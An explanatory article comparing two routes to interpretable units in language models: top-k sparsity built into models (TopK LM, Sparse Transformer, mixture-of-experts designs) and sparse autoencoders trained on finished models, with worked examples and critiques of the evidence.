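# Top-k layers trained into a model versus sparse autoencoders trained afterwards: two routes to units with one meaning

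## Neurons with mixed meanings, and two ways to get cleaner units

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. Such an explanation needs parts that a person can describe one at a time. Neurons in language models make poor parts because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to build the model with layers in which only the k strongest units can be active at any moment. The other is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to translate the model's internal numbers into units with clearer meanings.

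### Activations, the residual stream and the MLP

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers and keep a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at every token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector after ten layers is the token's initial vector plus everything those layers have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

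A layer adds to the stream in two steps. Attention moves information between token positions. Then the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple function σ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The entries of the long middle vector are the neurons, and a neuron's value on a token is its activation. σ is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Row i of W₁ is the pattern that makes neuron i fire. Neuron i then adds column i of W₂, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

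The activation function σ acts on each entry separately, which gives some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something. This reasoning doesn't apply to the residual stream, because we could rotate its whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that computes the same outputs with different values in the stream.

### Polysemantic neurons

Most neurons do not have a single meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a very small language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one kind of thing monosemantic. An investigator learns very little from seeing a polysemantic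 neuron fire. One member of the team scored units for interpretability without knowing which were neurons, and the median neuron got zero, meaning that the scorer could not even guess what it stood for.

Yet the model represented things that no neuron stood for. Text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of that model's training tokens. The team looked through the twenty strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic only once. But they also found a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, that picks out Arabic script with high precision when strongly active. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to it.

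### Superposition

The leading explanation for neurons with mixed meanings is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "past tense" or "inside a quotation". The superposition hypothesis is that models store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then takes part in many features and looks polysemantic.

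Such sharing can work because features are not active all the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

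The pentagon arrangement works better when features are rarely active. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 1. Measuring the stored vector along each of the five arrows gives 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far corners. A ReLU with a small negative offset removes all four false readings. Now suppose features 1 and 3 are active together. Their arrows add up to a vector that points exactly at feature 2, which is absent but reads 0.62, while the two present features read only 0.19 each, so no threshold can keep the present features and remove the absent one. If each feature is active one time in ten, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs. This rises to 81% if each is active half the time. Elhage and colleagues call the false readings interference, and a network trained on sparse features can tolerate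 some of it in exchange for storing more features.

In larger spaces the trade-off becomes far more favourable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that a number of neurons proportional to s² log m is enough to store m features, of which at most s are active at once, so that a simple weighted sum of neurons recovers each one to within a fixed error ε. The construction picks m directions so that any two overlap by less than ε/s, which random directions in a high-dimensional space will do. The s active features can then disturb a reading by at most ε in total. Squaring the number of features only doubles the neurons needed, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples them, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that no other arrangement avoids this. The result somewhat overstates the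 benefit of superposition, since it holds s fixed as the number of features grows. As Elhage and colleagues point out, if every feature has a set chance of being active, having more features also means that more are active at once, and capacity grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

All this shows that superposition is possible and useful. It is less certain that it happens in large language models, where Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it. The online essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Suppose one feature raises both of two neurons, and a second feature raises the first neuron and lowers the second. There are as many neurons as features and the two features' directions are at right angles, so nothing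 is in superposition, but the first neuron still fires for both features.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that starts with clean units and compresses them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and only the eight strongest allowed to fire. They then trained an ordinary MLP, with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could fire, to copy one of the sparse layers. For each sparse neuron, 80% of its contribution went to about 20 ordinary neurons, and 80% of what each ordinary neuron received came from about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined a unit that fires on "own" and promotes names of body parts, a unit that fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time, and two other unrelated units. The ordinary neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages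 of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, against 0.15 for a shuffled control. So compression produces neurons like those Bricken and colleagues found. It is still an inference that ordinary models acquire theirs this way, because they never have a wide sparse layer to copy.

### The top-k rule

If mixed neurons come from packing many features into few units, one response is to supply many units and let only a few be active at a time. The top-k rule does this directly. For a vector x, write τₖ(x) for its k-th largest entry. In the form that Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) give in *TopK Language Models*, the rule returns a vector y with

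yᵢ = f(xᵢ) if xᵢ ≥ τₖ(x), and yᵢ = 0 otherwise,

where f is a simple function such as ReLU. Take x = (0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4, 2.2, 0.9) and k = 2. The two largest entries are 3.1 and 2.2, so τ₂(x) = 2.2, and the result is (0, 3.1, 0, 0, 2.2, 0). ReLU alone would have removed only the −0.5 and left five of the six units active.

The top-k rule leaves the values it keeps at full size. Earlier SAEs encouraged sparsity by penalising the total amount of activation, which also pulls every genuine activation towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted the top-k rule at OpenAI partly to avoid this. The threshold, however, changes with the vector. The fourth entry, 1.4, becomes zero here but would be kept in a vector whose other entries were smaller. Raising it to 2.3 would turn the fifth unit off, from 2.2 to 0, even though the fifth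 unit's own input had not changed. Explaining why a top-k unit is off therefore requires looking at the other units too, which is not the case for an ordinary ReLU neuron.

Top-k layers differ in how they treat negative entries. Gao and colleagues add a ReLU so that no kept entry is negative. They report that this makes no visible difference to training, because with reasonable k the largest entries are almost always positive. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning models, instead ranks entries by absolute size. If the third entry above were −2.5, this version would keep 3.1 and −2.5 and drop 2.2.

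A second argument for keeping only the strongest activations does not depend on superposition. An ordinary neuron's meaning is most mixed across its full range of activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that neurons' top activations can be as monosemantic as the units of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Discarding weak activations therefore removes some of the mixture even without retraining the model, but it also removes whatever the model was using them for.

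### Inside the model or beside it

The same rule can stand in two quite different places. In the model of Korznikov and colleagues it is part of the MLP:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Suppose the six numbers above are V_in x. The layer then adds to the residual stream exactly 3.1 times the second column of V_out plus 2.2 times the fifth. The 1.4 and the 0.9 have no effect on anything afterwards, and the model learned all its weights under that restriction. Takahashi and colleagues apply the rule to the vector passed from one layer to the next instead of to the MLP's neurons, but there too, later layers receive only the values the rule keeps.

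An SAE works on a model whose training is over. Gao and colleagues take a copy of a residual-stream vector x and compute

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b

The entries of z are the SAE's units, called latents, and there are far more of them than entries in x, up to 16 million in the SAE that the team trained on GPT-4. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close to x as possible. If the six numbers are now W_enc(x − b), the SAE approximates x as b plus 3.1 times one learned direction plus 2.2 times another. The model never uses this approximation and continues computing with x, including whatever x̂ leaves out. Removing the SAE therefore doesn't change the model's output, whereas removing the top-k rule from a model trained with it changes the computation.

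Elhage and colleagues described three strategies in 2022, before top-k layers or SAEs had much of a record in language models. The first, which includes top-k layers, is to create models without superposition. This was easy in their toy networks, though the networks performed worse. They expected a large loss in real models, because a model with a fixed number of neurons gains so much from sharing them among features. They added that the real constraint is computation rather than the number of neurons, so a design that used little computation on inactive neurons might make dedicated neurons practical. The second strategy, dictionary learning, includes SAEs. It takes an ordinary model and searches afterwards for the directions that its features occupy. This cannot harm the model, but nobody knows beforehand how many directions to look for, the search is enormous, and training has already fixed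 how much superposition the model has. The third strategy is to change the model enough to make the later search easier, without trying to remove superposition altogether.

Top-k layers and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have different strengths. A top-k layer's output is exactly the sum of its active units' contributions, so a description in terms of those units matches what the model computes. An SAE's output is only an approximation, and its errors may matter. Takahashi and colleagues note that if an SAE has no latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, we cannot tell whether the SAE missed the concept or the model never represented it distinctly. However, a model redesigned with top-k layers loses some performance and needs extra width to recover it, while an SAE takes additional computation to train.

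The two routes can also be compared by whether they change the model. An exact account of a top-k model may or may not hold for the ordinary models that people use. A final comparison is how many units on each route have a single meaning. The top-k rule limits how many units are active, but not what activates them. Bricken and colleagues gave up on the first strategy in 2023 because neurons in their very sparse models still had mixed meanings.

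## Training a language model with top-k layers

Since Bricken and colleagues gave up on sparse architectures in 2023, two groups have trained language models with top-k layers and reported units much closer to having one meaning each. Takahashi and colleagues apply top-k to the residual stream, in a design they call TopK LM. Korznikov and colleagues apply it inside the MLP, in a much smaller model called Sparse Transformer.

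### The rule on the residual stream

TopK LM began as an attempt to do without SAEs. On their project page, Takahashi and colleagues ask why one shouldn't build the SAE into the language model "right from the start". They object that an SAE can miss a concept and requires extra training, and that two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting weights learn different features. This makes a feature hard to follow as a model learns, because each saved copy of the model needs its own SAE, and the latents of these SAEs may not correspond.

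Takahashi and colleagues start from Llama, a standard transformer design, with 8, 16 or 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 or 2,048 entries. After every layer except the last two, which stay dense, the model keeps the 64 largest entries of the vector it passes on and sets the rest to zero. This leaves about 6% of the entries active in the narrower model and 3% in the wider one. In a small test, a model with all eight layers sparse predicted text noticeably worse than one with two dense layers at the end. The researchers widen the residual stream to make up for the sparsity, but leave the MLPs at their old width so that the number of parameters grows only moderately. They trained each model on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text, in 20,000 steps.

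The rule doesn't apply at full strength from the beginning. Takahashi and colleagues phase it in, which they call annealing:

y = α f(x) + (1 − α) (f(x) ⊙ 1[x ≥ τₖ(x)])

Here f is the simple activation function, τₖ(x) is the k-th largest entry, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The bracket is 1 for entries at or above the threshold and 0 for the others. For an entry in the top k, the two terms add up to f(xᵢ) for any α. For any other entry, the second term is zero, so the result is α f(xᵢ). Annealing therefore leaves the top k entries unchanged and gradually shrinks the rest to zero. For the vector (0.2, 3.1, −0.5, 1.4, 2.2, 0.9) again, with k = 2 and ReLU for f, only the negative entry becomes zero at α = 1. At α = 0.5 the result is (0.1, 3.1, 0, 0.7, 2.2, 0.45), and at α = 0 it is (0, 3.1, 0, 0, 2.2, 0).

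α falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training, which is 4,000 steps, and the remaining 16,000 steps use the full rule. Takahashi and colleagues reasoned that the usual training recipes suit dense models, so it should help to start with a dense model and make it sparse later. The formula has a second useful effect. Under the full rule, a unit outside the top k has no influence on the output, so training has no information about how to improve it. While α is above zero, it still has some.

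Takahashi and colleagues report that annealing greatly improves convergence, but they give no figure for the improvement. In their ablations (experiments that change one part of the design at a time), they vary the number of dense layers, the value of k and the width, but they never remove annealing.

### The rule inside the MLP

Korznikov and colleagues wanted a language model whose true units are known, so that researchers could check whether SAEs and similar tools find them. Their model, Sparse Transformer, has five layers and a residual stream of 256 entries, and only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire at each token position. The output of an MLP layer at one position is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

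Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The stories' vocabulary and plots are simple enough that a very small model can learn to write fluently from them. The 35 models cover every combination of seven MLP widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons, and five settings of k (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). Each was trained for 300,000 steps, or about 4.9 billion tokens. All of them started from the same random seed and used the same data in the same order, so the differences between them should come from MLP width and k.

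Korznikov and colleagues use no annealing phase, and they reset neurons that rarely fire. With eight of 8,192 neurons firing on each token, the average neuron fires about once in a thousand tokens. Some neurons start with weights that almost never put them in the top eight, so they get almost no training signal and stay that way. Researchers call these dead neurons. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues found the neurons that fired fewer than five times per million tokens and gave them new random weights. They call this resampling, and it is a standard remedy in SAE training.

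Resampling worked well up to a certain width. In the model with 8,192 neurons and k = 8, 3.5% of the neurons were still dead at the end of training, but doubling the width to 16,384 raised that share to 22.9%. Korznikov and colleagues chose the 8,192-neuron version as their main model because it was the sparsest model with few dead neurons.

### What the position of the rule changes

The two models are sparse, and therefore readable, in different places. In TopK LM, the vector between layers is sparse. Each layer can pass only 64 values per token to the next, and a value from an early layer is lost if later layers produce 64 larger ones. The top-k rule does not limit the MLP neurons and attention inside each layer, so an investigator can see which 64 values leave a layer but not how the layer produced them.

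Sparse Transformer instead keeps its residual stream dense and uses the top-k rule to limit only what each MLP adds, so nothing already in the stream is lost. Each MLP's contribution is easy to list, but the vector it reads and the contributions from attention are as hard to interpret as in an ordinary model.

The top-k rule also removes the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because rotating the vector would change which entries are largest. In the MLP, the ordinary activation function has already removed that freedom.

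Units in TopK LM also correspond across layers. Each layer adds its output to the same entries of the residual stream, so entry 894 after layer 3 and entry 894 after layer 22 are the same unit. In Sparse Transformer, whose units are MLP neurons, neuron 894 in one layer is unrelated to neuron 894 in the next.

The stream's disadvantage is that it has few entries. The largest TopK LM in the main experiments has about a billion parameters, but its stream has only 2,048 entries, shared by every layer. If each entry stood for one feature, the model could carry at most 2,048 features between layers. Sparse Transformer has 40,960 MLP neurons for children's stories alone, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. It seems unlikely that 2,048 entries are enough for general web text unless many of them represent more than one feature.

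### Evidence from TopK LM

Takahashi and colleagues tested their units, which they call neurons, in three ways. They began by comparing 24-layer TopK LMs with a dense model on two measures of how selective a unit is. Token entropy measures how widely a unit's activation spreads over the vocabulary. Let p_d be the share of a unit's total activation that falls on token d, out of 32,000 tokens. Then

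H = −Σ p_d log p_d

A unit that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and the entropy rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the dense model, average entropy was 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers, fell sharply around layers 5 to 7, and climbed back to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the TopK LMs, it stayed between 6 and 7 through all the sparse layers, and was lower in the wider model than in the narrower one. It then jumped in the last two layers, where the top-k rule doesn't apply, which is a good sign that the rule makes the units more selective.

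I would be cautious about the gap between the two models, however.

The comparison is with single entries of an ordinary residual stream, a weak baseline because nobody expects those entries to be meaningful. The formula also requires non-negative activations, but an ordinary stream has many negative values. The dense model's score therefore depends on how one handles these values, which the definition doesn't specify.

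Semantic entropy is meant to allow for units that fire on several related words. For each unit, Takahashi and colleagues select the tokens with high average activation. They use the model's own token vectors to compute the similarity of each pair, then sort the similarities into 1,000 bins, giving more weight to frequent tokens. The score is the entropy of that histogram. The dense model scored 4.3 to 4.4 and the TopK LMs 3.0 to 3.7.

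A low semantic entropy shows that a unit is selective, but it is weak evidence that the unit's tokens belong together, because the entropy is low whenever the similarities are all alike, whether high or low. For example, if a unit fires only on "stone" and "Tuesday", comparing the two words with themselves and with each other gives just two different values. The score is then at most 1, well below the TopK LM average, although the unit is plainly polysemantic.

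Takahashi and colleagues then followed one unit through training. Entry 894 responds to the word "work" in layer 22, the last sparse layer. For about the first 1,000 steps, it responded selectively only in the lower layers, and later it did so in nearly every layer. Tracing this took no matching between dictionaries, a convenience SAEs lack, because the unit keeps the same slot throughout. At step 1,000, α was still 0.75, so the unit began to specialise while the model was mostly dense. The selective response could appear in nearly every layer simply because one early layer recognises the word and the residual stream carries the value forward unless something changes it.

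The last test was steering, or changing a unit's activation and watching how the model's text changes. Unlike entropy, this can show that a unit affects the output. Takahashi and colleagues picked units with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand from their strongest tokens, and added a constant, usually between 5 and 30, to one unit at every position. Given the prompt "Once upon a time," the unsteered model began a story about two brothers. Boosting a "science" unit led to a story about scientists trying to understand a changing world, and boosting a "history" unit led to a passage about Romans and Greeks.

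Other results were worse. The "work" unit produced a story about a power plant that soon became incoherent, with an engine "being driven by a huge engine". The "number" unit produced no story, only strings such as "seventeen: from the five: Three from the five five". The unit clearly influences number words, but at this strength it also breaks the grammar. Adding a large constant probably pushes the unit into the top 64 at every position, where it replaces a value the model needed. A shorter Japanese version that Takahashi and colleagues published in March 2026 repeats the "work", "history" and "science" examples but omits the "number" example. Neither version reports how often steering succeeds.

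Takahashi and colleagues claim interpretability comparable to that of SAEs in their abstract, but they don't test this in the main text, the appendices or the Japanese version. They could have trained an SAE on the dense model and scored its latents on the same measures. Without that comparison, their evidence shows only that top-k units are more selective than the entries of an ordinary stream.

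### Evidence from Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues used a more direct test, the AutoInterp score. They drew 100 neurons at random from a model, gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the passages that activated each neuron most, and had it write a description of the neuron. They then gave it 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't, and had it tell them apart using only the description. The score is the average accuracy.

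| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | AutoInterp score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 (0.51–0.61) |
| Dense, same loss as Sparse Transformer | 1,024 | none | 0.605 (0.55–0.65) |
| Dense, same width as Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | none | 0.667 (0.61–0.72) |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 (0.82–0.91) |

The dense model with 1,024 neurons predicts text about as well as Sparse Transformer, so a difference in prediction quality doesn't explain the gain in clarity. The dense model with 8,192 neurons is as wide as Sparse Transformer but scores only slightly better on clarity than the narrower dense models, so most of the gain must come from the limit on active neurons. Since guessing scores 0.5, the fairest comparison is the distance above 0.5, which is 0.366 for Sparse Transformer and 0.105 for the 1,024-neuron dense model.

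The test samples active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired, so it rarely includes weak activations, where meanings tend to be most mixed. This applies to the dense models as well, so it shouldn't account for the gap, but 0.866 probably overstates how well a description covers everything a neuron does. The comparison also doesn't include an SAE, so it can't show which of the two routes gives clearer units.

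Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand, four from each layer, using examples of strong, moderate and weak activation, and found a specific concept for each neuron. One fires on verbs of planning, such as "discussed" and "brainstorm". Another fires on the lesson at the end of a story. A third fires on a colon or dash that introduces a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow". The output weights are often interpretable too. For example, a neuron that fires on "being", in phrases like "being naughty", makes words such as "angry", "upset" and "jealous" more likely to follow.

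Clear neurons are more useful if a few of them are enough to explain a prediction. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", after which the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and searched for a small set, a circuit, that could produce the prediction with every other MLP neuron switched off. They used two measures:

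F = P(eat) with only the circuit's neurons ÷ P(eat) in the full model

C = P(eat) with the circuit's neurons removed ÷ P(eat) in the full model

An ideal circuit has F = 1 and C = 0. A circuit of 11 neurons reached F = 0.95 and C = 0.2. Some of its neurons, in the first layer, fire on the words "for", "something" and "to". Others, in the first two layers, represent a character and a state of hunger, and neurons in the last three layers raise the probability of verbs, including "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and made unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely. Removing 11 random neurons changed almost nothing.

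They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, at most 50 neurons were enough for F = 0.95, with a median of 12 and a range of 3 to 49. For scale, a ten-token prompt can produce at most 400 neuron activations across the five layers.

These circuits can reproduce a prediction without including every neuron that contributes to it. For a prompt ending in "looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the probability in place, so other neurons must support the same answer. The search left attention running as usual, so the circuits explain only what the MLPs contribute. All 16 prompts had a highly predictable next word, with a probability of at least 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues don't give circuit sizes for the dense models. They acknowledge that a model of this size learns mostly surface patterns and simple story conventions,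 and that it can't show neurons for abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

### Applying the rule to groups of neurons

Many large language models already contain a coarser top-k rule. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of several smaller MLPs, called experts. A component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Companies adopted this design to save computation, but it is also a form of sparsity, as Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show with a short rearrangement. Let expert j have activations z⁽ʲ⁾ and output weights W⁽ʲ⁾, and let ωⱼ be its score from the router. The output of the layer is

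Σⱼ ωⱼ W⁽ʲ⁾ z⁽ʲ⁾ = W z

where W places all the experts' weights side by side and z stacks their activations, each multiplied by its ωⱼ. The whole layer is one very wide MLP in which every neuron of an unselected expert is zero.

Within a selected expert, most neurons are still active. MoE-X, a model built by Yang and colleagues, reduces their number by using ReLU inside the experts and a router that favours the experts that would have the fewest active neurons. Counting those neurons exactly would mean running every expert, which routing is meant to avoid, so the router estimates the chance that a neuron will be positive. It bases this estimate on the average and spread of each expert's input weights, which it treats as draws from a bell curve. With two of eight experts running, about 4,091 of their 4,096 neurons were active under the usual smooth activation function. ReLU cut this to about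 313, and adding the new router cut it to 166.

Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X on chess, where the correct features are known. They trained models on written records of games and checked whether single neurons tracked any of 768 facts, one for each kind of piece on each square, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Their reconstruction score measures how well the reliable neurons together recover the whole board, with 1 being perfect. A dense model scored 0.608, an ordinary mixture of experts 0.734 and MoE-X 0.840. Most of the improvement over the ordinary mixture came from using ReLU, which gave 0.829 without the new router.

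Yang and colleagues got this result by starting MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model. When they trained it from scratch, it scored 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 that the dense model reached with extra training. The redesign seems to help much only when training starts from good weights.

The small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42 on a collection of web pages, compared with 22.83 for GPT-2 Small, an older dense model, and 18.36 for an ordinary mixture of experts. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. MoE-X uses 180 million parameters per token, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 Small, so some of its lead over GPT-2 comes from its size. GPT-2's perplexity rose to 31.60 when its activations were replaced with an SAE's reconstruction of them.

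Yang and colleagues compared their neurons with an SAE, using a version of AutoInterp on 1,000 random units. The small MoE-X matched the SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, and the medium one scored higher. The medium model is larger than GPT-2 Small, so the small model's result is more informative. It suggests that building sparsity into a model can give units about as easy to describe as an SAE's, at least at this small scale.

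Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied 12 existing models, some dense and some mixtures of experts, none of them redesigned for interpretability. For each of 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX and ordinary text, they trained a simple classifier that used only the k most informative neurons of a layer or expert. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is nearly dedicated to the concept. Classifiers on experts often did almost as well with one neuron as with many, while those on dense models did much worse with one. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. One mixture of experts also kept the advantage over a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

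Part of this advantage may come from the evaluation method. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting, as they acknowledge. This can also leave an expert with mostly positive examples, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. F1 measures how well a classifier finds the true cases without raising false alarms, and if 90% of the examples are positive, a classifier that labels them all positive scores 0.95. They also took the best result over every expert in every layer, which gives a mixture of experts many more chances at a high score than a dense model has.

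Their second idea was to describe whole experts instead of neurons. For each expert, they collected the passages where it changed the residual stream most, had the language model Gemini write a one-sentence description, and tested the description on new passages. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8. The descriptions tend to name narrow tasks. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, another completes chemical suffixes, and a third deals with the administrative geography of Iran.

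Herbst and colleagues then wrote sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 experts and checked whether the right expert contributed to the predicted word. The right expert usually ranked among the top eight in its layer, and the router left it out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. They didn't switch experts off to see whether the predictions changed, so the test shows which experts contributed but not whether the predictions depend on them. A description of an expert is also much coarser than a description of a neuron. It can identify the part of the model that closes a bracket, but it doesn't explain the thousands of neurons inside that part.

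## Training a sparse dictionary on a finished model

Top-k layers help only someone who can train a new model. For an existing model, the alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a dictionary of directions, one per latent, so that a few of them at a time add up to nearly any activation the model produces.

### The basic recipe

Researchers first choose where in the model to read its activations. Gao and colleagues read the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, because a late layer should contain many features without being devoted entirely to predicting the next token. Researchers then run the model on ordinary text and record the vector at each token position. Vectors from one document resemble each other, so they mix vectors from many documents before training. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, take at most 512 random positions from each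 text, keep about 160,000 positions in a buffer and draw every training batch at random from it. They also discard vectors more than 20 times longer than average, nearly all of which come from the first token of a text, because they would destabilise training.

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained in 2023 has this encoder, decoder and loss:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

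L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction in the dictionary. Training lowers the squared distance between x and x̂ plus an L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of all the latents.

Without the penalty, the dictionary could reconstruct x perfectly and still be useless. With twice as many latents as entries in x, one latent could copy the positive part of each entry and another the negative part, so the latents would be the original neurons again. The penalty favors describing x with a few latents. This works only if every column of W_dec has a fixed length, since otherwise training could halve all the latents and double all the columns, which lowers the penalty and leaves x̂ unchanged.

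Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful ways of finding sparse dictionaries. They preferred the SAE because it can train on very large datasets, and because a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features from superposition. They also preferred squared error because, unlike the loss used to train language models, it does not reward merging unrelated features in one unit.

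Their SAEs decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 512 to 131,072 latents, and they studied a dictionary of 4,096 most closely. They trained on 8 billion activations after finding that more data made the latents look sharper and easier to interpret. During training, they resampled dead latents, choosing new encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

### From a penalty to a fixed number of latents

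The L1 penalty makes an SAE's latent values too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent with value z accounts for an activation of true strength a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the SAE reconstructs a strength of 3 as 2.8, and further training does not correct this. The penalty also controls sparsity only indirectly, so a researcher who wants about 50 active latents per token has to train several SAEs with different values of λ and see which comes closest.

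Gao and colleagues removed both problems in 2024 by using the top-k rule, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had published in 2013, inside the autoencoder. The loss is then only the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², and exactly k latents are active. With 32,768 latents, top-k SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active latents, and the advantage grew with dictionary size. Cutting off weak activations also made latents easier to describe. Gao and colleagues used simple token patterns to describe when each latent fires. These patterns caught more than 1.5 times as large a share of activations on top-k SAEs as on ReLU SAEs, with only slightly lower precision.

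Dead latents become a serious problem in large dictionaries. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent begins by detecting the same direction that it writes. They also added a second, smaller loss that trains the strongest of the dead latents to reconstruct e = x − x̂, the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This gives dead latents a training signal and directs them to whatever the dictionary still lacks.

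With these changes, Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of its latents were dead. In an earlier SAE from Anthropic, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive. The GPT-4 dictionary had about 4,000 times as many latents as the one Bricken and colleagues had studied most closely a year before.

A fixed k, however, allows every token the same number of latents, even though some tokens carry much more information than others. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch. For n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest latent activations in the batch, whichever tokens they belong to. For example, with k = 2, a batch might contain one token with latent activations 3.1, 2.2 and 1.4 and another with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Ordinary top-k keeps 3.1 and 2.2 for the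 first token and 0.9 and 0.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 3.1, 2.2, 1.4 and 0.9, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

Outside training there may be no batch, and a token's latents should not depend on which other texts are in the same batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest activation kept in each of many batches, average these values to get a threshold θ, and afterwards keep every latent whose activation is above θ. This also makes latents easier to explain, because whether one is on no longer depends on how strong the others are.

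Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than top-k SAEs on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. Many of the single-latent tokens were the marker that starts every text, which carries almost no information. The researchers didn't test whether the latents were easier to interpret.

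### What researchers use in 2026

The main alternative to the top-k family is JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold. It needs a sparsity penalty, so the number of active latents is again hard to set in advance. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level that Bussmann and colleagues tried, but it disturbed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level, k = 16.

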